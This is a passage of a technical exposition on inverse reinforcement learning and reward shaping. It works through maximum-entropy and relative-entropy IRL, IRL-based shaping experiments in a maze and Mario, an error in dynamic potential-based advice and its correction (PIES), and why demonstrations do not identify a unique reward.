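so the inferred reward of A exceeds that of B by ln 4, or about 1.39. Only the difference follows from the data. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit as well as 11.39 and 10.

Ng and Russell's condition would instead give an inferred difference of zero, because a strictly optimal expert uses both routes only if they are equally good. The maximum-entropy model treats the two trips on B as variation expected from someone who mildly prefers A. Ten trips are little evidence, though. A 95% confidence interval for the expert's long-run share of trips on A runs from about 44% to 97%, which corresponds to reward differences between −0.2 and 3.7.

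With more than a few paths, a program has to search for the weights. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is w · f̃ − ln Z, and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f(ζ)

This is the expert's average feature counts minus the model's. A feature's weight goes up if the expert's average count for it is higher than the model's. The two-route example needs only one feature, which is 1 for route A and 0 for route B.

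| Weight of A | Model's share of A | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | +0.18 |
| 1 | 0.73 | +0.07 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

If the expert had taken route A every time, the gradient would be positive at every weight, and the weight would grow without limit. A common solution is to require the model to match the expert only approximately. If the model's share of A is allowed to be up to 0.05 below the expert's, the weight settles at ln 19, or about 2.94.

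The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so a program cannot list them all. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the model's feature counts in two passes. The backward pass starts at the possible end states and calculates, for each state and action, the sum of exp(reward) over all continuations. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. The forward pass starts at the initial state and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. Both passes need the transition probabilities.

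### Random outcomes

When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply exp(w · f(ζ)) by the probability of the transitions along the path. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it can fail badly for gambles. Suppose one action earns 1 for certain, while another earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Both earn 1 on average, but the approximate model compares the averages of exp(reward), which are about 2.7 for the sure reward and 2,204 for the gamble. It therefore predicts that the expert will choose the gamble about 800 times as often as the sure reward. Under this model, an expert who chose each equally often would appear to dislike gambling or to value the prize at less than 10.

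A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, averages over outcomes before it exponentiates. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, give its equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Both actions in the example now have Q = 1, so the model predicts the expert will choose them equally often. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this the most popular formulation of IRL.

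### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested their original model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Road networks suit the model because the outcome of each turn is certain. The network had over 300,000 road segments, and the researchers described each path with 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They trained the model on 20% of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination.

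They compared the model with three others. The first predicts the fastest route. The second, maximum margin planning, looks for weights under which the demonstrated routes score better than all alternatives by a margin. The third, the action-based model, treats each junction separately and gives a turn a higher probability when the best route after it is better.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct |
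|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The action-based model has a known flaw. If three routes are equally good but two of them begin with the same road, it assigns a probability of 50% to the third route and 25% to each of the other two. The maximum-entropy model assigns all three the same probability. In this test the flaw had little effect on the predicted routes. The two models were only one or two percentage points apart, although the difference was statistically significant. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether the inferred weights were right, because nobody knows the drivers' true preferences.

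### Relative-entropy IRL

Robots often operate in environments with unknown transition probabilities. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) presents a version of the maximum-entropy method that uses sampled trajectories instead.

It begins with a baseline policy. Let B(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ when the agent follows the baseline. The method looks for a distribution P over trajectories that stays as close as possible to B, which means minimising the relative entropy

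Σ P(τ) ln [P(τ)/B(τ)]

This is zero if P and B are identical and grows as they diverge. The constraint is that each average feature count under P must lie within a threshold εᵢ of the expert's average f̂ᵢ. The thresholds allow for sampling error and become smaller with more trajectories. The same derivation as before gives

P(τ) = B(τ) exp(w · f(τ)) / Z

The baseline policy is separate from the expert's policy, which affects this calculation only through the feature counts f̂. If the two policies were the same, then, apart from sampling error, B would already satisfy the constraints and all the inferred weights would be zero.

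The inferred reward describes what the expert prefers compared with the baseline. The two-route example makes this concrete. With an exact match, the expert's 8 trips in 10 on route A lead to three different rewards under three baselines:

| Baseline's share of A | Inferred advantage of A |
|---|---|
| 50% | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| 20% | ln 16 ≈ 2.77 |
| 80% | 0 |

For trajectories of fixed length, the formula reduces to that of Ziebart and colleagues if the baseline chooses uniformly among actions and every state has the same number of them. In random environments, it is then the same approximation as theirs and also overestimates how often an expert would gamble.

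The gradient for weight i is f̂ᵢ minus the average of fᵢ(τ) under P, with a correction of size εᵢ that pulls the weight towards zero. The average under P is the difficult part. Boularias and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to calculate averages under another. The agent follows any convenient sampling policy and records a batch of trajectories. Each trajectory then receives the weight

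v(τ) = [U(τ)/S(τ)] exp(w · f(τ))

Here U(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the baseline assigns to the actions in τ, and S(τ) is the same product for the sampling policy. The estimate is Σ v(τ)fᵢ(τ) / Σ v(τ). The full probability of a trajectory also includes the transition probabilities, but these are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so the method can be used without knowing them.

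Suppose the baseline takes each route half the time, while the sampling policy takes A 90% of the time and produces nine trips on A and one on B. Every update reuses these ten trips. When the reward weight is zero, each trip on A counts 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and the trip on B counts 0.5/0.1 = 5. Both routes then total 5, so the estimated share of A is 50%, matching the baseline. When the reward weight is ln 4, the total for A rises to 20, its share becomes 80% and, with the threshold at zero, the gradient is zero.

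Importance sampling can only reweight what the agent has sampled. In the corridor of cells 0 to 100, random trajectories of 100 steps almost never reach the end. If none do, the estimated count for reaching the goal is zero whatever its reward weight, so that weight rises indefinitely. The method needs no transition model, but it doesn't remove the exploration problem that makes sparse rewards hard to learn from.

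### How well relative-entropy IRL worked

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, using ten demonstrations and a uniformly random sampling policy. Both their method and maximum-entropy IRL with a learned transition model inferred rewards close to the true one. However, the researchers gave the second method the list of possible next states for each action, so it only had to estimate how often actions succeed.

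On a 50 × 50 grid with random starting positions, the learned model was inaccurate, and maximum-entropy IRL failed to infer the high reward at the goal. The relative-entropy method inferred a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten sampled trajectories. The researchers tested the inferred rewards by computing optimal policies from the true transition probabilities. This test isolates the quality of the reward, but a robot without a transition model would still have to learn its policy by trial and error.

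The last test was ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The researchers recorded 17 human movements and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. They altered the other seven slightly so that the ball missed the cup, and used these as starting points for learning in simulation. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the inferred reward gave a 100% success rate, averaged over three runs. However, one of the features was "the ball is in the cup", so the method only had to learn how much success matters. The search also began close to a successful human movement.

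### Reinforcement learning inside the loop

Most IRL methods, as Shiarlis and colleagues summarise them, guess the weights, find a policy for those weights, compare its feature counts with the expert's, adjust the weights and repeat. Finding the policy means solving a complete planning or reinforcement learning problem each time. On Abbeel and Ng's 128 × 128 grid, each iteration involved finding an exact solution to a task with 16,384 states, and their convergence plot covers 30 iterations.

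This is feasible if the transition probabilities are known and the task is small. If the agent has to learn by trial and error, each iteration may take many steps. Boularias and colleagues' racetrack test included a version of maximum margin planning that ran Sarsa at every update. It performed poorly because it needed so many samples.

If the task has no environment reward, a designer may have to accept this much computation. If the inferred reward is only a hint, solving 30 tasks of the same size to speed up one defeats the purpose. The inference then has to run in a simulator that needs little computation, avoid the inner loop, or produce a reward that helps with many later tasks.

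A survey by Arora and Doshi (2021) still lists the steep growth in computation with problem size among the field's central challenges. In *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hassani, Hallaji and colleagues (2024) found that IRL researchers had in recent years made it a priority to train with few environment steps.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) removes the inner loop from inference by training a network to predict reward functions from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the reward functions behind them. The trained network can then estimate the reward behind a new demonstration without solving a task for each guess. But this moves much of the work to an earlier stage, since the network needs many examples of behaviour whose reward is known. If simulated agents provide these examples, someone must first train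 or program an agent for each reward.

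## Using an inferred reward as a potential

Relative-entropy IRL needs no transition model and does not solve a full learning problem for each guess at the weights. It therefore takes little enough computation to be practical for producing a hint for a task that already has an environment reward. Suay, Brys and colleagues used it this way in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They hoped that a reward inferred from several demonstrations would smooth over the demonstrator's inconsistent moves, which the similarity potential copies one by one.

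Their method first records the states the demonstrator passes through and infers a weight for each feature. The inferred reward of a state is then

R_IRL(s) = w · f(s)

Suay and colleagues turn the inferred reward into a shaping reward F in two ways. Static IRL shaping uses the inferred reward as the potential, so Φ(s) = w · f(s). Dynamic IRL shaping learns a second value function during training and uses it as a dynamic potential, chosen so that F approaches the inferred reward.

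Suay and colleagues write that the baseline distribution in their inference step is the distribution of the expert's own trajectories. Taken literally, this would make every weight zero, because such a baseline already matches the expert. But the agents with static shaping behaved very differently from unshaped ones, so the weights cannot all have been zero. Their code probably used a different baseline, which they do not specify.

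### A reward is not a value

The ideal potential V∗ counts all the reward still to come from a state. A reward function gives only what the agent earns there now. Whether a reward makes a good potential therefore depends on its shape. The five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9 shows the difference for an agent in cell 2:

| Inferred reward of cells 0 to 3 | F for a step right | F for a step left |
|---|---|---|
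| 0, 0, 0, 0 (only the goal has a reward) | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (every visited cell has the same reward) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 (the reward rises toward the goal) | +0.175 | −0.275 |

All three rewards are consistent with a demonstrator who walks straight to the goal, but only the last one indicates which way the agent should go. The first is arguably the best description of the task, but it is useless as a potential because it is zero in every cell except the goal, and the goal's potential must also be zero because it is a terminal state.

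The choice of features largely determines the shape of the inferred reward. A single feature for "at the goal" gives the first shape, and using the cell number as the feature gives the third. The mostly-zero rewards that Ng and Russell's method favours therefore provide almost no signal for static shaping.

A reward that rises toward the goal can also mislead the agent when the route involves a detour. If a wall blocks the direct path, the agent has to move away from the goal temporarily, and a potential based on closeness penalises those steps. V∗ would rise along the detour because it accounts for the wall.

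If a designer uses a reward for actions as the potential, the shaping reward can discourage the advised action, as in the corridor. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tested this use on Cart Pole in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent received a penalty for dropping the pole and advice worth 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. They gave the same advice to different agents in different ways and counted how many steps each balanced the pole in the last tenth of its training. The maximum was 10,000 steps, and each figure is an average over 50 runs.

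| Use of the advice | Steps with γ = 0.8 | Steps with the best γ found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 (γ = 0.8) |
| Added directly to the reward | 6,357 | 9,511 (γ = 0.99) |
| Used as a fixed potential | 80 | 8,618 (γ = 0.99) |
| Turned into a dynamic potential | 8,662 | 9,982 (γ = 0.4) |

Ranking actions by Q′ without adding the potential back would explain the collapse to 80 steps, but the paper does not say whether the agent did this. After learning, Q′ for the advised push would be 0.1 too low, so the agent would choose that push only if its true advantage was larger than 0.1. If dropping the pole gives a reward of −1, then with γ = 0.8 a fall more than 10 steps away lowers the return by less than 0.1, and the agent would push the wrong way until the pole was about to fall. With γ = 0.99, a fall up to 229 steps away lowers the return by more than 0.1.

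Static IRL shaping avoids this failure because its potential depends only on the state and needs no correction, but the problem of shape can still affect it.

### How the dynamic version reproduces the reward

Dynamic IRL shaping sets out to give the agent the inferred reward itself at each step, instead of the change in it. It does so with the advice method of Harutyunyan and colleagues. Alongside its ordinary Q estimates, the agent learns a second table of values Φ(s, a) from the negative of the inferred reward:

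Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −R_IRL(s) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

where β is a second learning rate. Once Φ has settled, the bracket is zero on average. Rearranging it gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R_IRL(s)

The left side is the shaping reward F, so the agent receives the inferred reward on average. For example, if the inferred reward is 0.5 at every step of an endless task and γ = 0.9, then Φ settles at −5 and F = 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5.

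When outcomes are random, F also contains γ times the difference between the next pair's potential and its expected value. Φ is learned from the negated reward, so a high potential means that little inferred reward lies ahead. The term averages out to zero, but it lowers the shaping reward when the agent is lucky and raises it when the agent is unlucky. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead interpret it as a bonus for outcomes that are better than expected.

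### Ten demonstrations in a maze

Suay and colleagues compared both versions with an unshaped agent, one using the similarity potential, and one using HAT, which summarises the demonstrations as rules. The maze had continuous coordinates x and y between 0 and 1, and each move covered a distance of 0.02. The agent received −1 for each move, −10 for hitting a wall, and +10 for reaching the goal in the top right corner. Episodes lasted at most 6,000 steps, with no discounting.

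The first author recorded ten demonstrations, none of which touched a wall. Each agent then trained for 150 episodes, and the experimenters repeated this 25 times.

| Agent | Reward in the first episode | Average reward per episode | Episodes needed to pass the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | −3,730 | −1,010 | 110 |
| Static IRL shaping | −7,973 | −624 | 90 |
| Dynamic IRL shaping | −3,494 | −758 | 115 |
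| Similarity | −324 | −1,064 | 136 |
| HAT | −165 | −1,001 | 135 |

Over the whole of training, static shaping collected more reward than dynamic shaping, and both collected more than the other three agents, with p-values far below 0.0001. In the last episode, no two agents differed significantly. Shaping therefore sped up learning, as intended.

But static shaping more than doubled the total penalty in the first episode. An agent that uses all 6,000 steps and scores −7,973 has hit a wall about 219 times. This may be because the demonstrations recorded only x and y, and a weighted sum of these two coordinates can rise toward the top right corner but cannot represent a wall. An agent that follows it ends up against whatever wall lies in that direction.

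A large shaping reward could make this worse, and Suay and colleagues multiplied theirs by 100 in the maze. An agent that hits a wall stays where it was, so it receives no shaping reward and a penalty of 10. If it backs away, the penalty is 1 plus the lost potential. If one step away from the wall lowers the scaled potential by more than 9, hitting the wall again looks better until the agent has learned what lies beyond the detour.

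HAT and the similarity method show the opposite pattern. Both start from estimates that favour the demonstrated actions, so they do well immediately and then get worse. Suay and colleagues explain that each step on the good path gives a reward of −1, which gradually lowers the estimates for that path until untried actions look better. The agent then has to learn that those actions are bad. For these two agents, the episode counts in the table mark when they recovered.

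Suay and colleagues also stress that all the agents ended up better than the human demonstrator, whose average was −327.5. This claim is doubtful. In a doctoral thesis that describes the same experiments in more detail, Suay (2016) reports that the shortest path was 2.665 long and that the demonstrated paths were 27.4% longer on average. The demonstrated paths were therefore about 3.4 long, which would take an agent 170 steps at 0.02 per step. Yet the demonstrations took 337.5 steps on average, which fits only if the demonstrator moved about 0.01 per step, half as far as the agents.

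At the agents' step length, the same paths would have scored about −160, which is higher than the best final average of any agent (−166). HAT's first episode also supports this, since an agent that mostly copied the demonstrator scored −165. The demonstrator's score is still a usable benchmark for comparing the agents, but exceeding it does not show that they found better routes.

### Twenty thousand episodes of Mario

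The second task was the public version of Super Mario Bros. Suay and colleagues used a more detailed description of the game than Brys and colleagues, with 27 variables for nearby enemies, obstacles and Mario's movement. Finishing a level earned 1,024 points, dying lost 512, and collecting coins and defeating enemies earned small amounts. Every episode used a new random level. The demonstrator averaged 1,224 points over ten recordings. The experimenters ran each agent ten times.

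| Agent | Total reward (millions) | Episodes needed to pass the demonstrator | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 20.1 | 11,000 | 1,410 |
| Static IRL shaping | 22.3 | 10,000 | 1,432 |
| Dynamic IRL shaping | 25.7 | 4,000 | 1,399 |
| Similarity | 22.3 | 12,000 | 1,268 |
| HAT | 13.3 | never | 867 |

Suay and colleagues write that both their methods collected significantly more reward than the others in both tasks, with p below 0.0001. Their tests support this only for dynamic shaping. In Mario, static shaping beat the unshaped agent with p = 0.001 and collected practically the same total reward as the similarity method (p = 0.98). They also say that dynamic shaping learned faster in both tasks. In the maze, however, it passed the demonstrator five episodes later than the unshaped agent did, although it had collected more reward by the end.

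The final scores are hard to interpret because the printed p-values do not fit the averages. Dynamic shaping finished 532 points ahead of HAT with p = 0.23, while the similarity method was 401 points ahead with p = 0.02. Wide variation in HAT's scores would not explain this, since it would affect both comparisons. The differences in total reward are more reliable evidence.

Suay and colleagues suggest that the static version did better in the maze because the maze was too simple to benefit from a second value function. Mario has a large state space, and inferring a suitable reward for every part of it is difficult. In their view, the dynamic version did better there because its second value function can generalise across states and so make up for gaps in the inferred reward.

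Another possible explanation is the difference between a reward and a value. Suppose the demonstrator almost always moves right, so the inferred reward is 1 when Mario is moving right and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the setting used here, static shaping gives a reward of 0.9 when Mario starts moving right and then −0.1 for every step on which he keeps going. Dynamic shaping gives a reward that approaches 1 for each of those steps. The features in the maze were positions, and a change in position is a reasonable measure of progress, but many of Mario's features describe the current situation, and changes in them indicate little about progress.

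Suay and colleagues also varied how much of each demonstration the dynamic version could use. The final scores did not differ significantly between 100, 500 and 953 recorded states per demonstration, but the total reward rose with each increase, so longer recordings helped the agent learn faster.

### What the comparison leaves open

Both tasks used very few demonstrators, which Suay names as an important limitation of the thesis. In the maze, all 25 runs relied on the same ten recordings by a person who had also programmed the task. The small p-values therefore show that the result holds across random seeds, not across demonstrators. Suay also did not search the algorithms' settings exhaustively. The shaping reward had a scale of 100 in the maze and 1 in Mario.

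The inference step required demonstrations of equal length, so the experimenters repeated the last state of the shorter recordings in the maze and cut the longer ones in Mario. More seriously, Suay says the method has no way to check how good the inferred weights are, and people cannot interpret their effect once there are many state variables. A designer would discover that the weights were poor only by seeing the agent learn slowly.

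Neither task directly tested the hoped-for resistance to noisy demonstrations. An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Reward Shaping by Demonstration*, compared Gaussian similarity with relative-entropy IRL in Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Puddle World. The Gaussians sped up learning because they captured local information. The inferred reward could be more resilient to bad demonstrations, which makes sense because a single wrong move only slightly changes an average feature count.

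### The error behind the dynamic version

Suay and colleagues state that all their forms of shaping preserve the optimal policy. For static shaping, this follows from the theorem of Ng and colleagues if terminal states have zero potential, a condition Suay and colleagues do not mention. For dynamic shaping, they rely on a proof by Harutyunyan and colleagues that contains an error.

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let an expert reward actions directly without the agent learning to go in circles for the reward, as the bicycle agent had. On a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, they rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received this advice as a plain bonus got worse over 100 episodes because it learned to collect the bonus instead of reaching the goal. With the same advice given through a dynamic potential, an agent learned much faster than one without advice.

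The method also worked with advice from people. In the demonstration *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015), volunteers watched an agent play Mario and pressed a key whenever it did something good. They gave advice on about 45 steps during the first five episodes. In those episodes, advised agents averaged about 400 points and unadvised agents averaged −376. Over all 100 episodes, agents averaged 774 with expert advisers, 677 with non-experts and 470 without advice.

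Because the potential depends on the action, the agent should add it back when it chooses actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues derived how much to add by summing the shaping rewards from the start of learning. The sum telescopes and leaves the potential of the first state-action pair at time 0:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ₀(s, a)

They concluded that if all potentials start at zero, there is nothing to add back, so the agent can choose the action with the largest Q′.

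Behboudian and colleagues showed that this holds only for the very first decision. An agent that chooses an action at time t collects shaping rewards from time t onwards, so the sum leaves the potential as it stands at that moment:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

By then Φₜ is no longer zero, and it differs between actions. Setting the starting values to zero does not help. Harutyunyan helped write this correction, as did Matthew Taylor, who also co-wrote the paper on IRL shaping.

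The consequence is easiest to see once Φ has settled. Let Q_A(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of future advice rewards. Since Φ is learned from the negated advice, it settles at −Q_A, and the formula becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_A(s, a)

These are the same values the agent would learn if the designer added the advice directly to the environment reward. In the long run, the dynamic potential therefore has the same effect as the unsafe bonus it was meant to replace.

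Yet in the 20 × 20 grid, the plain bonus trapped the agent and the dynamic potential did not, although according to the values above it eventually would. With γ = 0.99, pushing right against the right-hand wall forever is worth 100 in advice, while the direct route to the goal is worth about 32, including the goal's reward of 1. But the shaping reward takes time to build up. With the experiment's learning rate of β = 0.1, an agent that starts pushing against the wall receives a negative shaping reward for roughly the first 94 pushes, because each push lowers the potential the agent arrives at. This probably drove the agents away from the wall during the experiment's 100 episodes.

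### Bad advice in a two-by-two grid

Behboudian and colleagues tested the error with deliberately harmful advice. They used a four-cell grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.3. The "expert" gave the agent a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. A policy-invariant method might learn more slowly under such advice but should still find the shortest route to the goal.

With the original method, agents settled on longer routes than necessary, on average over 50 runs. To check whether the agents had stopped exploring too early, the researchers raised the initial share of random actions from 10% to 30% and 50%, but this did not help. With the correct potential added back, the agents converged to the shortest route.

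The numbers match the formula for Q′. From a cell next to the goal, entering the goal is worth 1. Stepping away gives 1 in advice, and the agent can return and repeat this every two steps, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10. An agent that maximises the sum of reward and advice therefore goes back and forth instead of entering the goal.

### Why the correction removes the benefit

The corrected agent ranks actions by Q′ + Φₜ. Behboudian and colleagues gave it good advice, a reward of 1 for each move toward the goal, and found that it learned more slowly than an agent without advice.

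This is expected once Φ has settled, because adding Φ = −Q_A to Q + Q_A leaves Q, so the advice cancels out. Before then, the correction can subtract more than the advice has added. Suppose an advised action had a potential of −0.5 when the agent last updated its estimate, so that Q′ is 0.5 above the unshaped estimate. If the potential has since fallen to −0.8, the corrected value is 0.3 too low. Good advice keeps lowering potentials, so the agent tends to undervalue the actions the expert recommends.

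The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts the findings that the original method can change the optimal policy and that the correction loses much of the practical benefit.

Dynamic IRL shaping very probably has the same error. This is inferred from the formulas, because Behboudian and colleagues tested the advice method but not its use with inferred rewards. Suay and colleagues use the same shaping reward and the same update for the second value function, and they do not describe adding the current potential back when the agent chooses actions. If their agents chose actions by Q′ alone, then in the long run they were maximising the environment reward plus the inferred reward.

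Their experiments show no sign of damage, since the dynamic agent's final scores did not differ significantly from the unshaped agent's in either task. But the demonstrator was trying to do well in both tasks, so the inferred reward probably agreed with the environment reward on most choices. The results are good evidence that an inferred reward can speed up learning, but they provide little evidence about what happens when it is wrong.

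### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the environment reward unchanged. The agent learns Q from the environment reward alone and learns Φ separately from the negated advice, as before. It then chooses the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. Since −Φ approaches Q_A, the agent initially ranks actions by roughly Q + Q_A, the same sum that misled the earlier method. The difference is that PIES keeps the two parts in separate tables, so it can reduce the weight of the advice without having to undo anything in Q. After C episodes, the agent acts on Q alone. If it continues to explore enough for Q to converge, bad advice can delay the optimal policy but not replace it.

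In the four-cell grid, PIES found the shortest route despite the bad advice. Good advice helped only a little, because an unadvised agent also learns this easy task within a few episodes. On the 20 × 20 grid and Cart Pole, PIES learned faster than both the unadvised agent and the corrected version of the earlier method. The researchers did not include the original, uncorrected method in this last comparison, so it is unclear whether PIES gives up any speed in return for its guarantee. They later published the method in a journal as *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (2021).

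The guarantee holds for any C, but the speed of learning depends on choosing C well. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the best. In the four-cell grid, the best C was 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice. It was 100 on the larger grid and 200 on Cart Pole. A designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot choose the best C in advance.

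An inferred reward could replace the advice in PIES without any other change. The designer would then have to judge the quality of the demonstrations in order to set C. Suay calls measuring that quality extremely important future work and says it is not clear how to do it in a way that applies across different tasks.

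## Why demonstrations do not determine a single reward

Suay had no way to check the weights that relative-entropy IRL returned, partly because many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. The invariance theorem of Ng and colleagues makes shaping safe, but it also means that we cannot tell from an optimal policy whether the expert was pursuing R or R plus a potential-based term, however many demonstrations we have.

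### Two rewards for the same behaviour

Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, A and B, by pressing one of two buttons. From either room, the left button leads to A and the right button leads to B. The task never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The expert's reward, which we call the room reward, is 1 for each step that starts in B and 0 for each step that starts in A.

The expert follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, so it chooses each button with probability proportional to exp(Q). Being in B is worth 1 more than being in A, but this gain arrives one step after the press and is discounted to 0.9. Pressing right is therefore worth 0.9 more than pressing left, and the expert presses right 71% of the time in both rooms.

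A different expert earns 0.9 for each press of the right button, regardless of the room. It also presses right 71% of the time, so recordings of the two experts would be statistically identical.

The button reward is the room reward plus a potential-based term with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. For example, pressing right in B gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = 0.9, and pressing left in B gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0.

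### Every reward that fits

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found all the rewards that fit an expert of this kind. They assume that the expert maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. In the two-room example, λ = 1. Such an expert chooses action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ]

where v is its value function. Q is the immediate reward f(s, a) plus the discounted value of the next state. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

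f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′)v(s′)

Demonstrations let us observe the policy π but not its value function v. Cao and colleagues proved that for every function v, there is exactly one reward under which π is optimal and has v as its value function.

In both rooms, log π is −0.34 for the right button and −1.24 for the left. If v is zero everywhere, the formula gives these two numbers as the reward, which is the button reward minus a constant. If v is 12.41 in A and 13.41 in B, the formula gives the room reward, which is 0 for both buttons in A and 1 for both buttons in B.

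Counting the unknowns also shows that demonstrations do not determine a single reward. A task with n states and k actions has nk rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

### What other kinds of data leave open

Demonstrations are only one source of information about a reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several sources leave undetermined even with unlimited data. A "noisy expert" in the table follows either the maximum-causal-entropy model or the similar Boltzmann-rational model, which chooses actions with probabilities that depend on the optimal Q∗.

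| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact Q-function | How an action's reward is divided among its possible next states |
| Policy of a noisy expert | The division among next states, and any potential-based term |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Total reward of every complete trajectory | Potential-based terms with Φ = 0 in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
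| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential-based terms with equal Φ in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions |

When outcomes are random, the reward for an action can be divided differently among the possible next states without changing any Q value. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0.

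Comparisons of trajectory fragments leave the least ambiguity about the reward because a fragment can be a single step. If a labeller compares one step with an empty fragment, how often they prefer each one determines the reward for that step. Labellers cannot make this comparison when they are shown only complete trajectories.

Noise in the comparisons can help determine the reward by showing how strongly a labeller prefers one trajectory to another. Under the standard model, a labeller who prefers one trajectory 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more than the other. A labeller who never makes mistakes reveals only which one they prefer. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noise depends heavily on its exact form. Their results also assume that the expert or labeller behaves as the model says.

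Recorded trajectories contain less information than a complete policy. A noisy expert tries every action, so its recordings eventually cover every reachable state. An optimal expert may never visit most states, and the rewards there can take any values that don't make it worthwhile to leave the expert's path.

### When the ambiguity matters

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if a designer wants an optimal policy for the environment in which the expert acted, because all the rewards that fit a noisy expert have the same optimal policies there. Skalse and colleagues identify noiseless comparisons in an environment with random outcomes as an exception. For example, knowing that a person prefers A to B and B to C does not determine whether they would give up B for an even chance of A or C.

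The ambiguity matters when the rules change. Suppose an engineer swaps the wires in the two-room example, so that the left button now leads to B. An agent trained on the room reward learns to press left, but an agent that maximises the button reward keeps pressing right, so it stays in A and earns nothing under the room reward.

The button reward fails under the new wiring because it includes a shaping term computed under the old wiring. That term gives 0.9 for pressing right because that button used to lead to B. If the designer had stored the shaping term as a separate function of s and s′, it would still be harmless, because pressing left now leads to B and would earn the 0.9.

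Letting the reward depend on the next state creates another problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities in a new environment differ from those in training, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can have any average in the new environment. For example, suppose an action leads to room A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1 in a simulator, but the real probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Rewards of −1 for reaching A and 9 for reaching B average 0 in the simulator and 1 in reality. Multiplying both rewards by −100 still gives an average of 0 in the simulator, but −100 in reality. The demonstrations from the simulator fit both versions equally well.

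### Observing the expert under different rules

More demonstrations of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity, but demonstrations under different rules can. The two experts in the rooms differ as soon as the wiring, the discount factor or the time horizon changes:

| Situation | Right presses with the room reward | Right presses with the button reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring, γ = 0.9 | 71% | 71% |
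| Swapped wiring, γ = 0.9 | 29% | 71% |
| Original wiring, γ = 0.5 | 62% | 71% |
| Last press before a known deadline | 50% | 71% |

Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two experts in different environments, or with different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. The experts must have the same reward, and their environments or discount factors must differ enough. Subtracting the formula for f in one environment from the formula in the other cancels the reward and leaves a system of linear equations for the two unknown value functions. The environments differ enough if this system determines at least one of the value functions up to a constant, and Cao and colleagues then call the pair "value-distinguishing."

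*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same reward, because that reward then explains both experts. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts.

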